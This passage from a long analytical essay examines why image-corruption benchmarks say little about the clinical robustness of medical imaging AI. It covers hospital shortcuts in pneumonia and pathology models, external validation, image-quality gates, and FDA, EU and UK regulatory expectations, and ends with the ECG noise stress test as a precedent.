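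A radius of 1.5 also covers only very small changes to an image. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, and these images have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values on a scale from 0 to 1. If all the values shift equally, the guarantee covers a change of up to 1.5 / √150,528 in each, or about 0.004, which is roughly one step on a scale from 0 to 255. Turning a single white pixel black is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. Hussein and colleagues designed the method to resist deliberate attacks, where tiny changes matter, and its guarantee provides almost no evidence about how a model handles a badly lit slide.

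Verifying a larger set would help only with the faults it includes. A model can be proven robust to every brightness shift that a laboratory will produce and still miss a tumour with a stray thread across it. To cover such threads, which Schömig-Markiefka and colleagues laid over prostate slides, someone would have to specify how long, thick and dark a thread can be, where it can lie and, for probabilistic robustness, how often each kind occurs.

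## Clinical failures that corruption tests do not contain

A corruption test changes how images look and leaves the rest of the test set unchanged. Even a laboratory that specified every possible thread, fingerprint and badly set lamp would apply them all to the same slides from the same patients. The test would still miss failures that occur on sharp images, so the completeness premise is false.

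Suppose each test case consists of an image $x$, a diagnosis $y$ and the hospital $h$ that supplied it. A corruption $c$ changes only the image, turning $(x, y, h)$ into $(c(x), y, h)$. If pneumonia is far more common at one hospital than at another, that difference remains after the corruption, and a model that predicts the diagnosis from signs of the hospital can still do so.

Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on something that accompanies the disease in its training data but isn't part of the disease. *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a review of cancer imaging, gives surgical clips, text on the image and scanner-specific noise as examples. If a corruption leaves such a clue recognisable, the model passes the test. If a corruption such as blur hides the clue, the score falls, but the developer will probably blame the blur and train on blurred images,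 which may only teach the model to recognise the clue in them.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

In the classic case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, or both, and kept those from a network of hospitals in Indiana for testing.

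At Mount Sinai, 34.2 percent of X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent at NIH and 1.0 percent in Indiana. The network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone, 0.733 on NIH's alone, and 0.815 on Indiana's.

A model can do better on the mixed test set than on either hospital's X-rays alone because AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. The published results imply that about 92 percent of the pneumonia cases in the mixed set came from Mount Sinai and about 80 percent of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, would therefore get 0.92 × 0.80, or 74 percent, of the pairs right. In roughly another 24 percent, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and guessing would get half of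 those right, for a total of about 86 percent. Zech and colleagues tested this rule and measured an AUC of 0.861.

The networks could easily have learned such a rule. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9 percent of the X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Hiding the token would not have been enough to conceal the hospital, because in a sample of 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions per picture were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95 percent certainty.

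To test whether networks exploit the difference between hospitals, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia at NIH (%) | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | .899 | .641 |
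| 9 | 1 | .860 | .650 |
| 5 | 5 | .739 | .732 |
| 1 | 9 | .807 | .703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | .849 | .683 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from those hospitals, but none of that improvement carried over to Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for .641 and .732 overlap. The gap between the two test sets is much clearer, and was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets but not for the balanced one.

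Zech and colleagues did not corrupt their X-rays, but slightly blurring the mixed test set would probably have left the hospitals easy to tell apart. A network that relied on those differences could have kept most of its high AUC. A developer would then have reported that the model was robust to blur, even though it was partly detecting whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai.

The problem also occurs within a single hospital. A network could tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent, compared with 32.8 percent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they later looked at the images. For the bedside pneumonia model, the portable machine may be a clue, because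 staff use it for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department.

### Different patients and different labels

A model can also become much less useful at a new hospital without getting any worse at its task. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a model's alarms that are correct. If $p$ is the share of patients with the disease, then

$$\mathrm{PPV}=\frac{\mathrm{Se}\,p}{\mathrm{Se}\,p+(1-\mathrm{Sp})(1-p)},$$

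where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The network that Zech and colleagues trained at Mount Sinai had a sensitivity of 95.0 percent and a specificity of 43.2 percent there, and 48 percent of its alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but with pneumonia in only 1 percent of patients, the formula gives a PPV of 1.7 percent. Among 1,000 patients, the network would find 9 or 10 cases and raise about 560 false alarms.

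The actual PPV in Indiana was 1.1 percent, because specificity fell as well. Most of the drop from 48 percent would have happened even if the network had worked equally well in both places. A corruption test on Mount Sinai's X-rays can't reveal this, since every corrupted copy of the test set has the same share of pneumonia cases.

The corrupted copies also keep the original labels. Mount Sinai's high pneumonia rate was partly due to sicker patients, but its labelling software also marked an X-ray as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Some positive predictions that were correct under those labels would be false positives at a hospital with a stricter definition.

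A model's performance can change even within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 detection model on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution. The model's AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which continued until January 2022. The periods overlap, so time may not explain the whole difference, but a hospital could not assume that the earlier result still held.

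### Hospital signatures in current pathology models

Recent tests suggest that pathology foundation models have not fully learned to ignore which hospital an image came from, even though they are larger than the older pneumonia networks and trained on more varied data. These models turn each tile, a small square of a tissue slide, into a list of numbers, which developers use to build a classifier for a particular diagnosis.

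Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested 20 such models on 20,400 tiles of tumour and normal tissue. A simple classifier labelled each tile from the tiles with the most similar model outputs. It identified the tissue type with a balanced accuracy of 93 to 99 percent, and the medical centre the tile came from with 91 to 100 percent.

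A model that records the medical centre does not have to use it, so Grisi and colleagues also measured which signal is stronger when the two compete. For each tile $i$, they calculated the average distance $d^{\mathrm{SO}}(i)$ to the five most similar tiles with the same tissue type from other centres. They did the same for the five most similar tiles with the other tissue type from the same centre, $d^{\mathrm{OS}}(i)$. The margin is

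$$\frac{d^{\mathrm{OS}}(i)-d^{\mathrm{SO}}(i)}{d^{\mathrm{OS}}(i)+d^{\mathrm{SO}}(i)}.$$

If a tumour tile is at a distance of 0.3 from tumours at other centres and 0.2 from normal tissue at its own, the margin is −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2. A negative margin means the centre affects these distances more than the disease does.

For 13 of the 20 models, the typical tile had a positive margin. But every model had some tiles without one, from 9.2 percent of tiles for the best model to 99.3 percent for the worst. An average would hide these tiles, and a hospital would want to know whether they come disproportionately from a particular kind of tumour or patient.

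To test whether this matters for diagnosis, the researchers trained simple classifiers on data in which the medical centre predicted the correct label more and more strongly. Models with higher typical margins lost less performance as this shortcut grew stronger. On the tumour tiles, the rank correlation was 0.88 at centres included in the training data and 0.64 at new ones. This is good evidence that the margin measures a real weakness. However, the researchers created the shortcut deliberately, so the losses do not estimate error rates in a laboratory. The method also requires someone to suspect beforehand which clue a model might use, and to label it.

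Earlier work had similar results. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found only one model, Virchow2, in which cancer type had more influence than medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) attributes the classification errors in that study to misleading similarities between tissue from the same centre.

Some of these models do well on deliberately damaged images. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested 12 pathology foundation models under 11 perturbations and, separately, on data chosen to differ from the training data. The foundation models beat older convolutional networks on both tests, so resistance to damage and performance on unfamiliar data can improve together. Yajnik and colleagues report that two mid-sized models, UNI2 and Virchow2, match or beat larger ones. Yet when Grisi and colleagues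 tested a UNI2 model, the margin was zero or negative for 37 percent of tiles.

Adding more corruptions would only partly close this gap. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) attributes the differences between medical centres to staining, scanners, laboratory protocols and surgical techniques. The studies of matched tissue showed that software can imitate a different stain and sometimes a different scanner. Differences in how surgeons remove tissue are much harder to imitate.

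### What external validation finds

External validation tests a finished model on data from sites that supplied none of its training data, so it can expose shortcuts, unfamiliar patients and labelling differences that nobody thought to simulate. The 81 percent figure cited earlier, for radiology algorithms that did worse externally, comes from a review of 86 algorithms, *External validation of deep learning algorithms for radiologic diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022). *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly a quarter of the algorithms lost at least 0.10 in AUC. The size of the losses is more informative than the 81 percent, because chance alone would have lowered the results of about half the algorithms even if the new sites had been no harder than the old ones.

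Suleman and colleagues reviewed more recent studies and reported that specificity fell by up to 24 percentage points, while sensitivity mostly stayed above 85 percent. But only six studies met their criteria, and only four of those included both measures.

| Task | Sensitivity, internal (%) | Sensitivity, external (%) | Specificity, internal (%) | Specificity, external (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
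| COVID-19, chest CT | 87.9 | 83.4 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 96 | 95 | 68 | 67 |
| Nasopharyngeal cancer, MRI | 79.5 | 74.3 | 91 | 92.8 |
| Neck fractures, CT | 85 | 86 | 94 | 70 |

The 24-point drop comes entirely from the neck-fracture study. Specificity rose in two of the other three studies, and external sensitivity was above 85 percent in only two of the four. The review's broad pattern is therefore weaker than its summary suggests, though its median AUC loss of about 0.03 seems to describe these studies fairly.

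The neck-fracture result is still serious. The external patients were older than those in the original data, and the model gave false alarms for 15 of the 50 without a fracture. Even allowing for the small sample, specificity was probably no higher than about 81 percent. Older necks may look different in ways unrelated to image quality, so testing the model on blurred scans of the original patients might not have predicted these false alarms.

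A commercial product can lose sensitivity too. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* describes a tool for detecting neck fractures that was cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. Its sensitivity was about 90 percent in one large study but about 55 percent in a later real-world evaluation, meaning it missed nearly half of the fractures.

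Some comparisons show no significant drop in performance on outside data. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning*, a meta-analysis of software that detects macular degeneration in retinal photographs, reports an average sensitivity of 91 percent in nine studies with external validation and 90 percent in five without. Specificity was 94 percent with external validation and 91 percent without, and neither difference was statistically significant. These averages come from different algorithms in different studies, so they can't show whether any one algorithm got worse on outside data. Zech and colleagues' own single-hospital networks did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained.

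External validation can also miss failures. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. A model that learns to detect the tube could do well at any hospital with the same practice, then miss collapsed lungs in new emergency department patients, who don't have a tube yet. Unlike a corruption test, external validation also can't by itself isolate the cause of a drop in performance.

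### When the service refuses an image

Poor image quality can also harm patients when the model refuses to grade the image. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes this problem with Google's retinal screening system in Thailand. The system rejected photographs as too poor to grade, including some that nurses thought were readable. Many clinics could not darken the room properly, so good photographs were hard to take. Nurses spent time on retakes, and some patients had to travel to a specialist or come back another day.

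This kind of check is an image-quality gate. It protects patients from answers based on unreadable images, but how well it does so depends on what happens next. Let $r$ be the share of diseased patients whose images the gate rejects, and $a$ the share of those who then see a specialist. If the specialist misses nobody, the sensitivity of the whole service is

$$\mathrm{Se}_{\mathrm{service}}=(1-r)\,\mathrm{Se}_{\mathrm{model}}+r\,a.$$

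Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with eye disease. The gate rejects 200 of their photographs, and the model detects disease in 97 percent of the other 800, which is 776 people. If everyone rejected sees a specialist, the service finds 976 people with disease. If only half of them do, it finds 876. Without the gate, if the model detected disease in 70 percent of the 200 poor photographs, the service would find 916. In this example, the gate helps only if more than 70 percent of the rejected patients see a specialist, and testing the model cannot show whether they will.

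A successful retake before the patient leaves lowers $r$, so a better lamp or a darker room may help more than a more robust model. If the gate reliably stops badly blurred images, the model's performance at severity level 5 is almost irrelevant, and an average over all five levels makes the service look worse than it is. In the Danish general practices, by contrast, the software graded every photograph that experts found unreadable, so its performance on very poor images mattered a great deal.

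Published accuracy figures often don't account for low-quality images. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection*, a systematic review, found that 8 of 35 studies excluded such images and the other 27 reported nothing about image quality. Readers of these studies can't tell how many patients would have needed another image or a different test.

Clinicians can also overrule the model. This probably works best for the failures that corruption tests contain, because doctors can see that an image is blurred and know to be careful. When a shortcut causes the mistake, the image may be sharp and the model's confidence high. A doctor who knows the patient's symptoms might still catch the mistake, but trust in the model could make that less likely.

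### Vision-language models as quality gates

A hospital might use a vision-language model to decide which images are good enough. Ratings that Ouaari and colleagues collected from 16 such models suggest this would be unreliable. On clean images, the models' average ratings ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 out of 5. If a clinic rejected every image rated below 3, it would probably reject most good images with one model and accept most of them with another.

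Some models rated damaged images higher than clean ones. Impulse noise, which scatters bright and dark pixels over the picture, raised InternVL-14B's ratings of one set of mammograms by 31.4 percent. Ouaari and colleagues suggest that models may mistake the noise for signs of disease, since calcium specks in the breast can look similar. A gate with this fault would be more likely to let through a noisy mammogram than a clean one.

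Irrelevant text in the prompt also changed the ratings. Describing a clean image as coming from a world-class institution raised ratings by 17.2 percent on average, while mentioning an old device lowered them by 14.7 percent. The image was the same each time, even though old equipment does tend to take worse pictures. A gate that behaved like this would reject more good images from poorly equipped clinics, whose patients may also find it hardest to come back.

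The study compared each model's ratings with its own ratings of clean images, not with radiologists' opinions. It also asked general questions of models not adapted to the task, so a purpose-built quality checker might do much better. A hospital would still need to test the checker separately, because a diagnostic model's corruption score doesn't cover it.

### Narrow tests and broad claims

People who build corruption benchmarks can fairly reply that no test covers everything. A crash test, to use Imam's comparison, doesn't measure a car's brakes, which misleads nobody unless the manufacturer calls the car safe in every respect. External validation would have missed the chest-tube shortcut, yet nobody concludes that it is useless. "The model's AUC fell by 0.01 under mild blur on X-rays from these two hospitals" could be true and useful even if the model relies on recognising the hospital,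 but it would be a mistake to shorten it to "the model is robust".

This reply is right about the tests, but it makes whoever reports the result responsible for stating its limits. A single "robustness" score doesn't show which patients and hospitals it covers, and the claim about the tongue-photograph model shows how easily such limits are left out.

Researchers can also design perturbations to find shortcuts. *RoentMod* describes software that adds a disease to an otherwise normal chest X-ray, so that the correct answer changes in a known way. When the researchers added one disease, existing models' predictions for others also rose. Some of these increases may be reasonable, since fluid in the lungs can resemble pneumonia, but they can also reveal that a model relies on the wrong feature. A similar program could draw a chest tube on an X-ray of healthy lungs. If the model then reported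 a collapsed lung, the developer would have found a fault that blurring images is not designed to reveal.

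## How regulators would assess a corruption score

To sell the bedside pneumonia model in the United States, a developer has to meet a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) standard that depends on the route to market. None of the routes requires the developer to show that the model is robust in general. Most developers of moderate-risk devices file a 510(k) and have to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For the riskiest devices, developers have to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. A third route, De Novo, is for low- or moderate-risk devices with nothing comparable on the market.

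A model might be intended to alert radiologists to possible pneumonia on adults' bedside X-rays. A corruption score of 70 doesn't show how many patients with pneumonia the model would find, or whether radiologists would do better with its help. The same test could still support a narrower claim, such as "sensitivity stays above 85 percent under slight motion blur". FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for developers, lists non-clinical bench studies among the kinds of evidence that can support a device, and a corruption test would be submitted as one of these.

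A corruption score may be most useful in a 510(k), which compares a new device with one already on the market. The developer could run both on the same blurred X-rays and report their sensitivities. This resembles dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's, except that hospitals already use the baseline. Matching the older device on blurred images would not be enough. If that device has no AI, FDA can find the new one equivalent only if, among other things, it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A neural network that may be recognising which hospital took the X-ray, rather than the pneumonia, could well raise such a question.

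### What the draft guidance asks for

FDA published the draft on January 7, 2025. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the final version on the B-list, which is for documents FDA intends to publish if resources permit. That fiscal year ended on September 30, 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early October. Even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means a recommendation.

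The draft addresses robustness but has no section on corruption benchmarks. Where the risk justifies it, FDA wants developers to assess how the model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". For image classifiers, an appendix on performance validation gives examples such as shifting or rotating the image, changing the lighting, and adding random noise. FDA expects sensitivity to these changes to be a particular problem in software that uses an ordinary smartphone camera, such as apps that assess skin lesions.

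The appendix discusses these changes under precision, which is how much a device's output varies when someone measures the same patient repeatedly. One measure of precision is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. If three X-rays of one patient get pneumonia probabilities of .42, .50 and .58, the mean is .50, the standard deviation is .08, and the coefficient is 16 percent. With a cut-off of .45, the device would flag only two of the three X-rays.

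A precision study doesn't establish whether the patient has pneumonia, so a model that is consistently wrong can do well in it. FDA presents such studies partly as a cheap way to improve a product before the main clinical study. Corruption tests could serve the same purpose. A developer who finds in an afternoon that the model misses pneumonia in mildly blurred images can fix this before paying for a trial.

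The main evidence for a diagnostic device is its accuracy on patients. For software that helps doctors interpret medical images, FDA says the primary evidence is typically a reader study, which compares how well doctors do with and without the device. A corruption benchmark tests the model without doctors, so even a perfect score would not show whether doctors do better with the pneumonia model.

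### How reviewers would examine the premises

Several FDA recommendations would expose a weak corruption test, although FDA does not use the terms "fidelity" or "independence". FDA recommends that developers process test data only in ways that represent the real data the model will receive. A blur filter meets this condition only if it represents the blur that occurs at the bedside. FDA also wants a full explanation of how developers generated any synthetic data and why it suits its purpose. Its definition of synthetic data excludes anything that contains real information about individuals, so a blurred copy of a real X-ray may not strictly count, but it would need the same explanation.

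Developers should also describe any data augmentation, keep the test data away from the people building the model, and generally use test data from hospitals that supplied no training data. A reviewer could then compare the training augmentations with the test corruptions. If both use the same blur program, the result is little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar blur. FDA also asks how the tested version differs from the one to be released. These differences matter because retraining can change a corruption score.

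The FDA would also have little use for an average over 15 corruptions. It asks for results by patient group, clinical site and equipment, including the brand of camera, because good performance in some groups can hide poor performance in others. It also warns that models can learn shortcuts, such as relying on a ruler that appears in every photograph of a melanoma. These are especially hard to notice when the test data have the same flaw.

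FDA generally does not accept a good average result in the primary analysis unless the analysis also accounts for statistical uncertainty. Developers should set a performance goal beforehand and compare it with the relevant limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. Suppose the goal is a sensitivity of .85 on blurred X-rays. A model that finds 90 out of 100 cases has an estimated sensitivity of .90, but the interval runs from about .83 to .94, so the model fails because the lower limit is below the goal. If it finds 360 out of 400, the interval runs from about .87 to .93, and it passes. The developer could not turn 100 cases into 400 by blurring each X-ray at four strengths, because FDA expects the calculation to account for repeated results from the same patient.

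### Images that the device refuses

Many devices check image quality before making a diagnosis, and FDA is concerned that this check can make the diagnosis look more accurate than it is. The agency describes two hypothetical phone apps, A and B, that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease. App A looks more accurate than B because it rejects more photographs as too poor to use, and some of those may be good photographs of difficult cases.

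The FDA recommends reporting how many images the check rejects, then repeating the analysis with every rejected image counted as a model error. In a hypothetical example of 1,000 people with the disease, this worst-case analysis reverses the ranking.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs rejected | 150 | 30 |
| Cases found among the rest | 816 | 892 |
| Sensitivity, accepted photographs (%) | 96.0 | 92.0 |
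| Sensitivity, rejected cases counted as missed (%) | 81.6 | 89.2 |

The worst case is too harsh if the people with rejected photographs see a specialist, but it is a good check on a corruption test of a complete device. As the blur increases, the device may reject more images and keep only the easy ones, so its accuracy could stay level or even rise. The developer should therefore report the share of images rejected at each severity level and the results on the rest.

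Hospitals may never see these figures. FDA publishes a summary for most devices it authorises, and the draft recommends that the summary describe the datasets, the type of model and its limitations, the statistical uncertainty and any plans for updates. The list doesn't include robustness tests, so a developer could follow the recommendations and still leave out a corruption test that FDA's reviewers had read.

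### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

FDA has begun to consider a more formal role for benchmarks, but only for devices that use generative AI. The plan would not apply to a pneumonia classifier, though it could apply to a vision-language model that drafts X-ray reports. Most of the more than 1,000 AI devices FDA has authorised are not generative, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

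FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper open for comment until October 19, on August 18, 2026. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not specify what evidence the agency will expect in future submissions. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could be months or years away. In Covington's reading, FDA does not intend to create a separate standard of evidence for generative devices.

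In its press release, FDA compares the approach to how physicians train and qualify. A device would first go through non-clinical benchmarking, then clinical confirmation to check whether it performs as intended. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten benchmarking elements, from which developers would choose based on the device's use and risk. Only one covers robustness, reliability and reproducibility. It tests whether a device's answers hold up when someone repeats a question, rewords it, changes the order of the information or continues a long conversation. A device that reads X-rays would presumably need tests with damaged images too.

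Several of FDA's questions also bear on whether a benchmark score can be trusted. Innolitics reports that FDA lists three weaknesses of public benchmarks:

- contamination, when a model has already trained on the test data
- saturation, when most models score so well that the test no longer separates them
- test data that do not represent real use

Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says FDA asks how developers should account for differences between synthetic and real data. FDA also asks whether outside organisations could keep test data secret from developers, an arrangement similar to the sealed test sets that would protect independence.

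Developers would have to test the finished device, because its instructions, safeguards and user interface can change its answers. A MediMeta-C score for the underlying vision-language model would therefore be little evidence of how a product built on it performs. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), a paper from FDA's laboratories, likewise holds that assessing generative AI requires a comprehensive understanding of the clinical task.

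Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) also describes five forms that clinical confirmation could take. The developer could test the device on past patients' data, run it in a hospital without showing staff its answers (shadow deployment), try it on trained actors, have clinicians judge its answers on real cases, or carry out a prospective study. Shadow deployment would complement a corruption test well. The device would receive tilted, blurred and underexposed X-rays as often as they occur in that hospital, so nobody would have to estimate how much weight to give each corruption.

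FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of a model and one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a fair point about expensive clinical studies, but corruption tests cost so little that there is hardly any reason to postpone them. Monitoring may find a missed pneumonia only after the patient has been harmed, and only if someone later establishes the right diagnosis.

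Corruption scores could also be part of the monitoring. One of the FDA's ideas is to repeat benchmarks on a schedule and whenever the underlying model changes. If a device found 90 percent of pneumonia cases under mild blur before an update and 80 percent after it, the developer would have good reason to investigate, even if the simulated blur were not very realistic.

### Robustness in European law

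In the European Union, the pneumonia model has to meet the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform in line with its intended use. For most diagnostic software, an independent certifier called a notified body checks the developer's evidence. The AI Act will add requirements for AI devices that need this check, because it classifies them as high-risk.

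Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. A badly exposed X-ray presumably counts as one of these, but the article doesn't list corruptions or set severity levels or a pass mark. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a device that reliably asks for a new X-ray may comply as well as a device that can interpret the bad one.

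The AI Act also requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the developer has tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A radiologist reading the instructions could use "Sensitivity was 92 percent on clear X-rays and 84 percent under moderate motion blur" but would get little from "Corruption error: 70."

These rules were due to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late. Devices on the market before the new date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A developer who starts selling the pneumonia model in 2027 could therefore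 stay outside Article 15 for years, though this may depend heavily on whether retraining counts as a significant change.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply to medical devices alongside the MDR. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a proposal to move the MDR to a different section of the Act's annex, which would have kept those requirements from applying to devices directly. The final compromise rejected it. Machinery did get an exemption, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). The industry association MedTech Europe had wanted a single set of rules under the existing device laws and was disappointed, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

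The Omnibus spares device makers some duplication. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026), it limits certain AI Act requirements where the MDR protects health, safety and fundamental rights at least as well, provided that overall protection does not fall. The European Commission has until August 2, 2027, to settle the details. It could decide that the MDR's requirement for reliable performance already covers much of Article 15, or that a separate robustness requirement adds something. Until then, it is safer for developers to test their devices on foreseeable image faults, because the MDR already requires manufacturers to manage foreseeable risks.

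### Britain and the technical standards

Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 15. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates diagnostic software under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are older than the deep networks in these benchmarks. In 2021, it joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing ten principles for good machine learning practice. One is that testing should show how a device performs under clinically relevant conditions. The principles are not binding, but under them, as under the American draft guidance, a corruption counts as evidence to the extent that it represents something that occurs in the clinic.

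Technical standards could fill some gaps in the laws. The first part of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, a 2021 technical report, describes methods without setting requirements. The second part, from 2023, is a full standard on formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof that DiSanto and Khodapanah Aghdam tried on small X-ray networks. ISO/IEC has also been working on a third part about statistical methods, which would be closer to a corruption score.

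Neither published part is specific to medicine or lists the faults an X-ray model must withstand. By 2025, IEC, the international body for electrical standards, was drafting IEC 63450, a standard on testing AI-enabled medical devices. Such a standard could make corruption tests easier to compare, but developers would probably still have to justify the faults and the pass mark for each device.

### Treating the corruption program as a simulation

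A blur program is a simulation because it is meant to predict how a model will behave on X-rays that really came out blurred. FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computational modelling already provides a method for judging simulations. Engineers use such simulations to predict, for example, whether a stent will break after years of heartbeats. The guidance covers models based on physics or other first principles and excludes standalone machine learning, so applying it to a corruption score is only an analogy. The blur program corresponds to the engineers' simulation, and the pneumonia model to the stent.

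Regulators would first state the question that the evidence should help answer. It should be specific enough to test, such as "Does the model still find at least 85 percent of pneumonia cases when the patient moves during the exposure?" rather than "Is the model robust?"

The developer then defines the context of use, which states what a piece of evidence is meant to show and for which decision. For the pneumonia model, the developer might plan to add simulated movement to X-rays from three hospitals, at strengths measured on real bedside X-rays. The results, together with a clinical study, would determine whether the label needs a warning about blur. This context of use is like one line of a robustness specification with the decision added. It would be hard to write one for a whole MedMNIST-C score, because the score averages results across faults that matter for different decisions.

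Next, the developer considers how much the simulation influences the decision and how much harm a wrong decision could do. FDA combines the two into "model risk", and the higher the risk, the more thorough the validation should be. Covington notes that a separate FDA draft on using AI in decisions about drugs combines similar factors, so the agency doesn't limit this approach to physical simulations. The table applies model risk to four possible uses of the blur test.

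| Use of the blur test | If the result is wrong | Reasonable validation |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a version for further development | Wasted work | Check that the program does what its description says |
| Add to a clinical study that includes blurred X-rays | A misleading detail on the label | Have radiologists compare real and simulated blur |
| Replace blurred X-rays in the study of a tool that only reorders a radiologist's list | Some late diagnoses | Compare the model's mistakes on a modest set of real and simulated cases |
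| Replace them in the study of a tool that clears X-rays without a radiologist | Missed pneumonia | Show close agreement on real blurred X-rays from several hospitals |

The last use would require a substantial experiment. Suppose the developer promises beforehand that the model's sensitivity under real and simulated blur will differ by no more than 5 points, with 95 percent confidence. Hospitals supply pairs of X-rays from patients with pneumonia, one spoiled by movement and one good retake, and the developer adds simulated movement to the retake. If the model gives different answers to the real and simulated versions for 10 percent of patients, the experiment needs about 154 patients, even if the two sensitivities turn out to be identical:

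$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{154}}\approx 0.05.$$

This is a lot of work for one fault, but once the program has passed, the developer could reuse it for later versions of the model in the same context of use. A regulator might still want occasional checks, because a new version could respond to details that the old one ignored.

Medical corruption benchmarks have much less validation than this. The references Di Salvo and colleagues cite for their corruptions show that the faults occur, which is enough for the first row of the table. The study comparing simulated CT noise with real noise goes further, but it did not compare a diagnostic model's mistakes on the two.

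### A precedent from heart monitoring

Medical devices that analyze electrocardiograms (ECGs) are already tested on artificially degraded recordings. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and software counts the beats and looks for abnormal rhythms. When a patient moves, the electrodes pick up noise that can look like extra beats. In 1984, George Moody, Warren Muldrow and Roger Mark described a test for this problem that is now called the noise stress test.

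The noise came from physically active volunteers who wore ordinary ECG recorders, with the electrodes placed where they would not pick up the heartbeat. This gave half an hour each of three kinds of noise: slow drift, muscle activity and electrode movement. The public version of the test adds the electrode-movement noise to two clean half-hour ECGs at six strengths. After five clean minutes, noisy and clean stretches alternate every two minutes. Because the original ECGs are clean, experts could mark every beat before the noise was added.

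The strengths have a physical unit, unlike severity levels 1 to 5. The signal-to-noise ratio in decibels is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\mathrm{signal}}}{P_{\mathrm{noise}}},$$

where $P$ is the power of the heart's signal or of the noise. The test runs from 24 decibels, at which the signal has about 250 times the power of the noise, down to −6, at which it has only a quarter. A developer can report how many beats the software misses and how many it invents at each level, so a reader can see where it starts to fail.

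The noise stress database is one of the test databases in ANSI/AAMI EC57, an American standard for testing and reporting the performance of heart-rhythm software. The FDA recognises the standard, so developers can cite it in their submissions.

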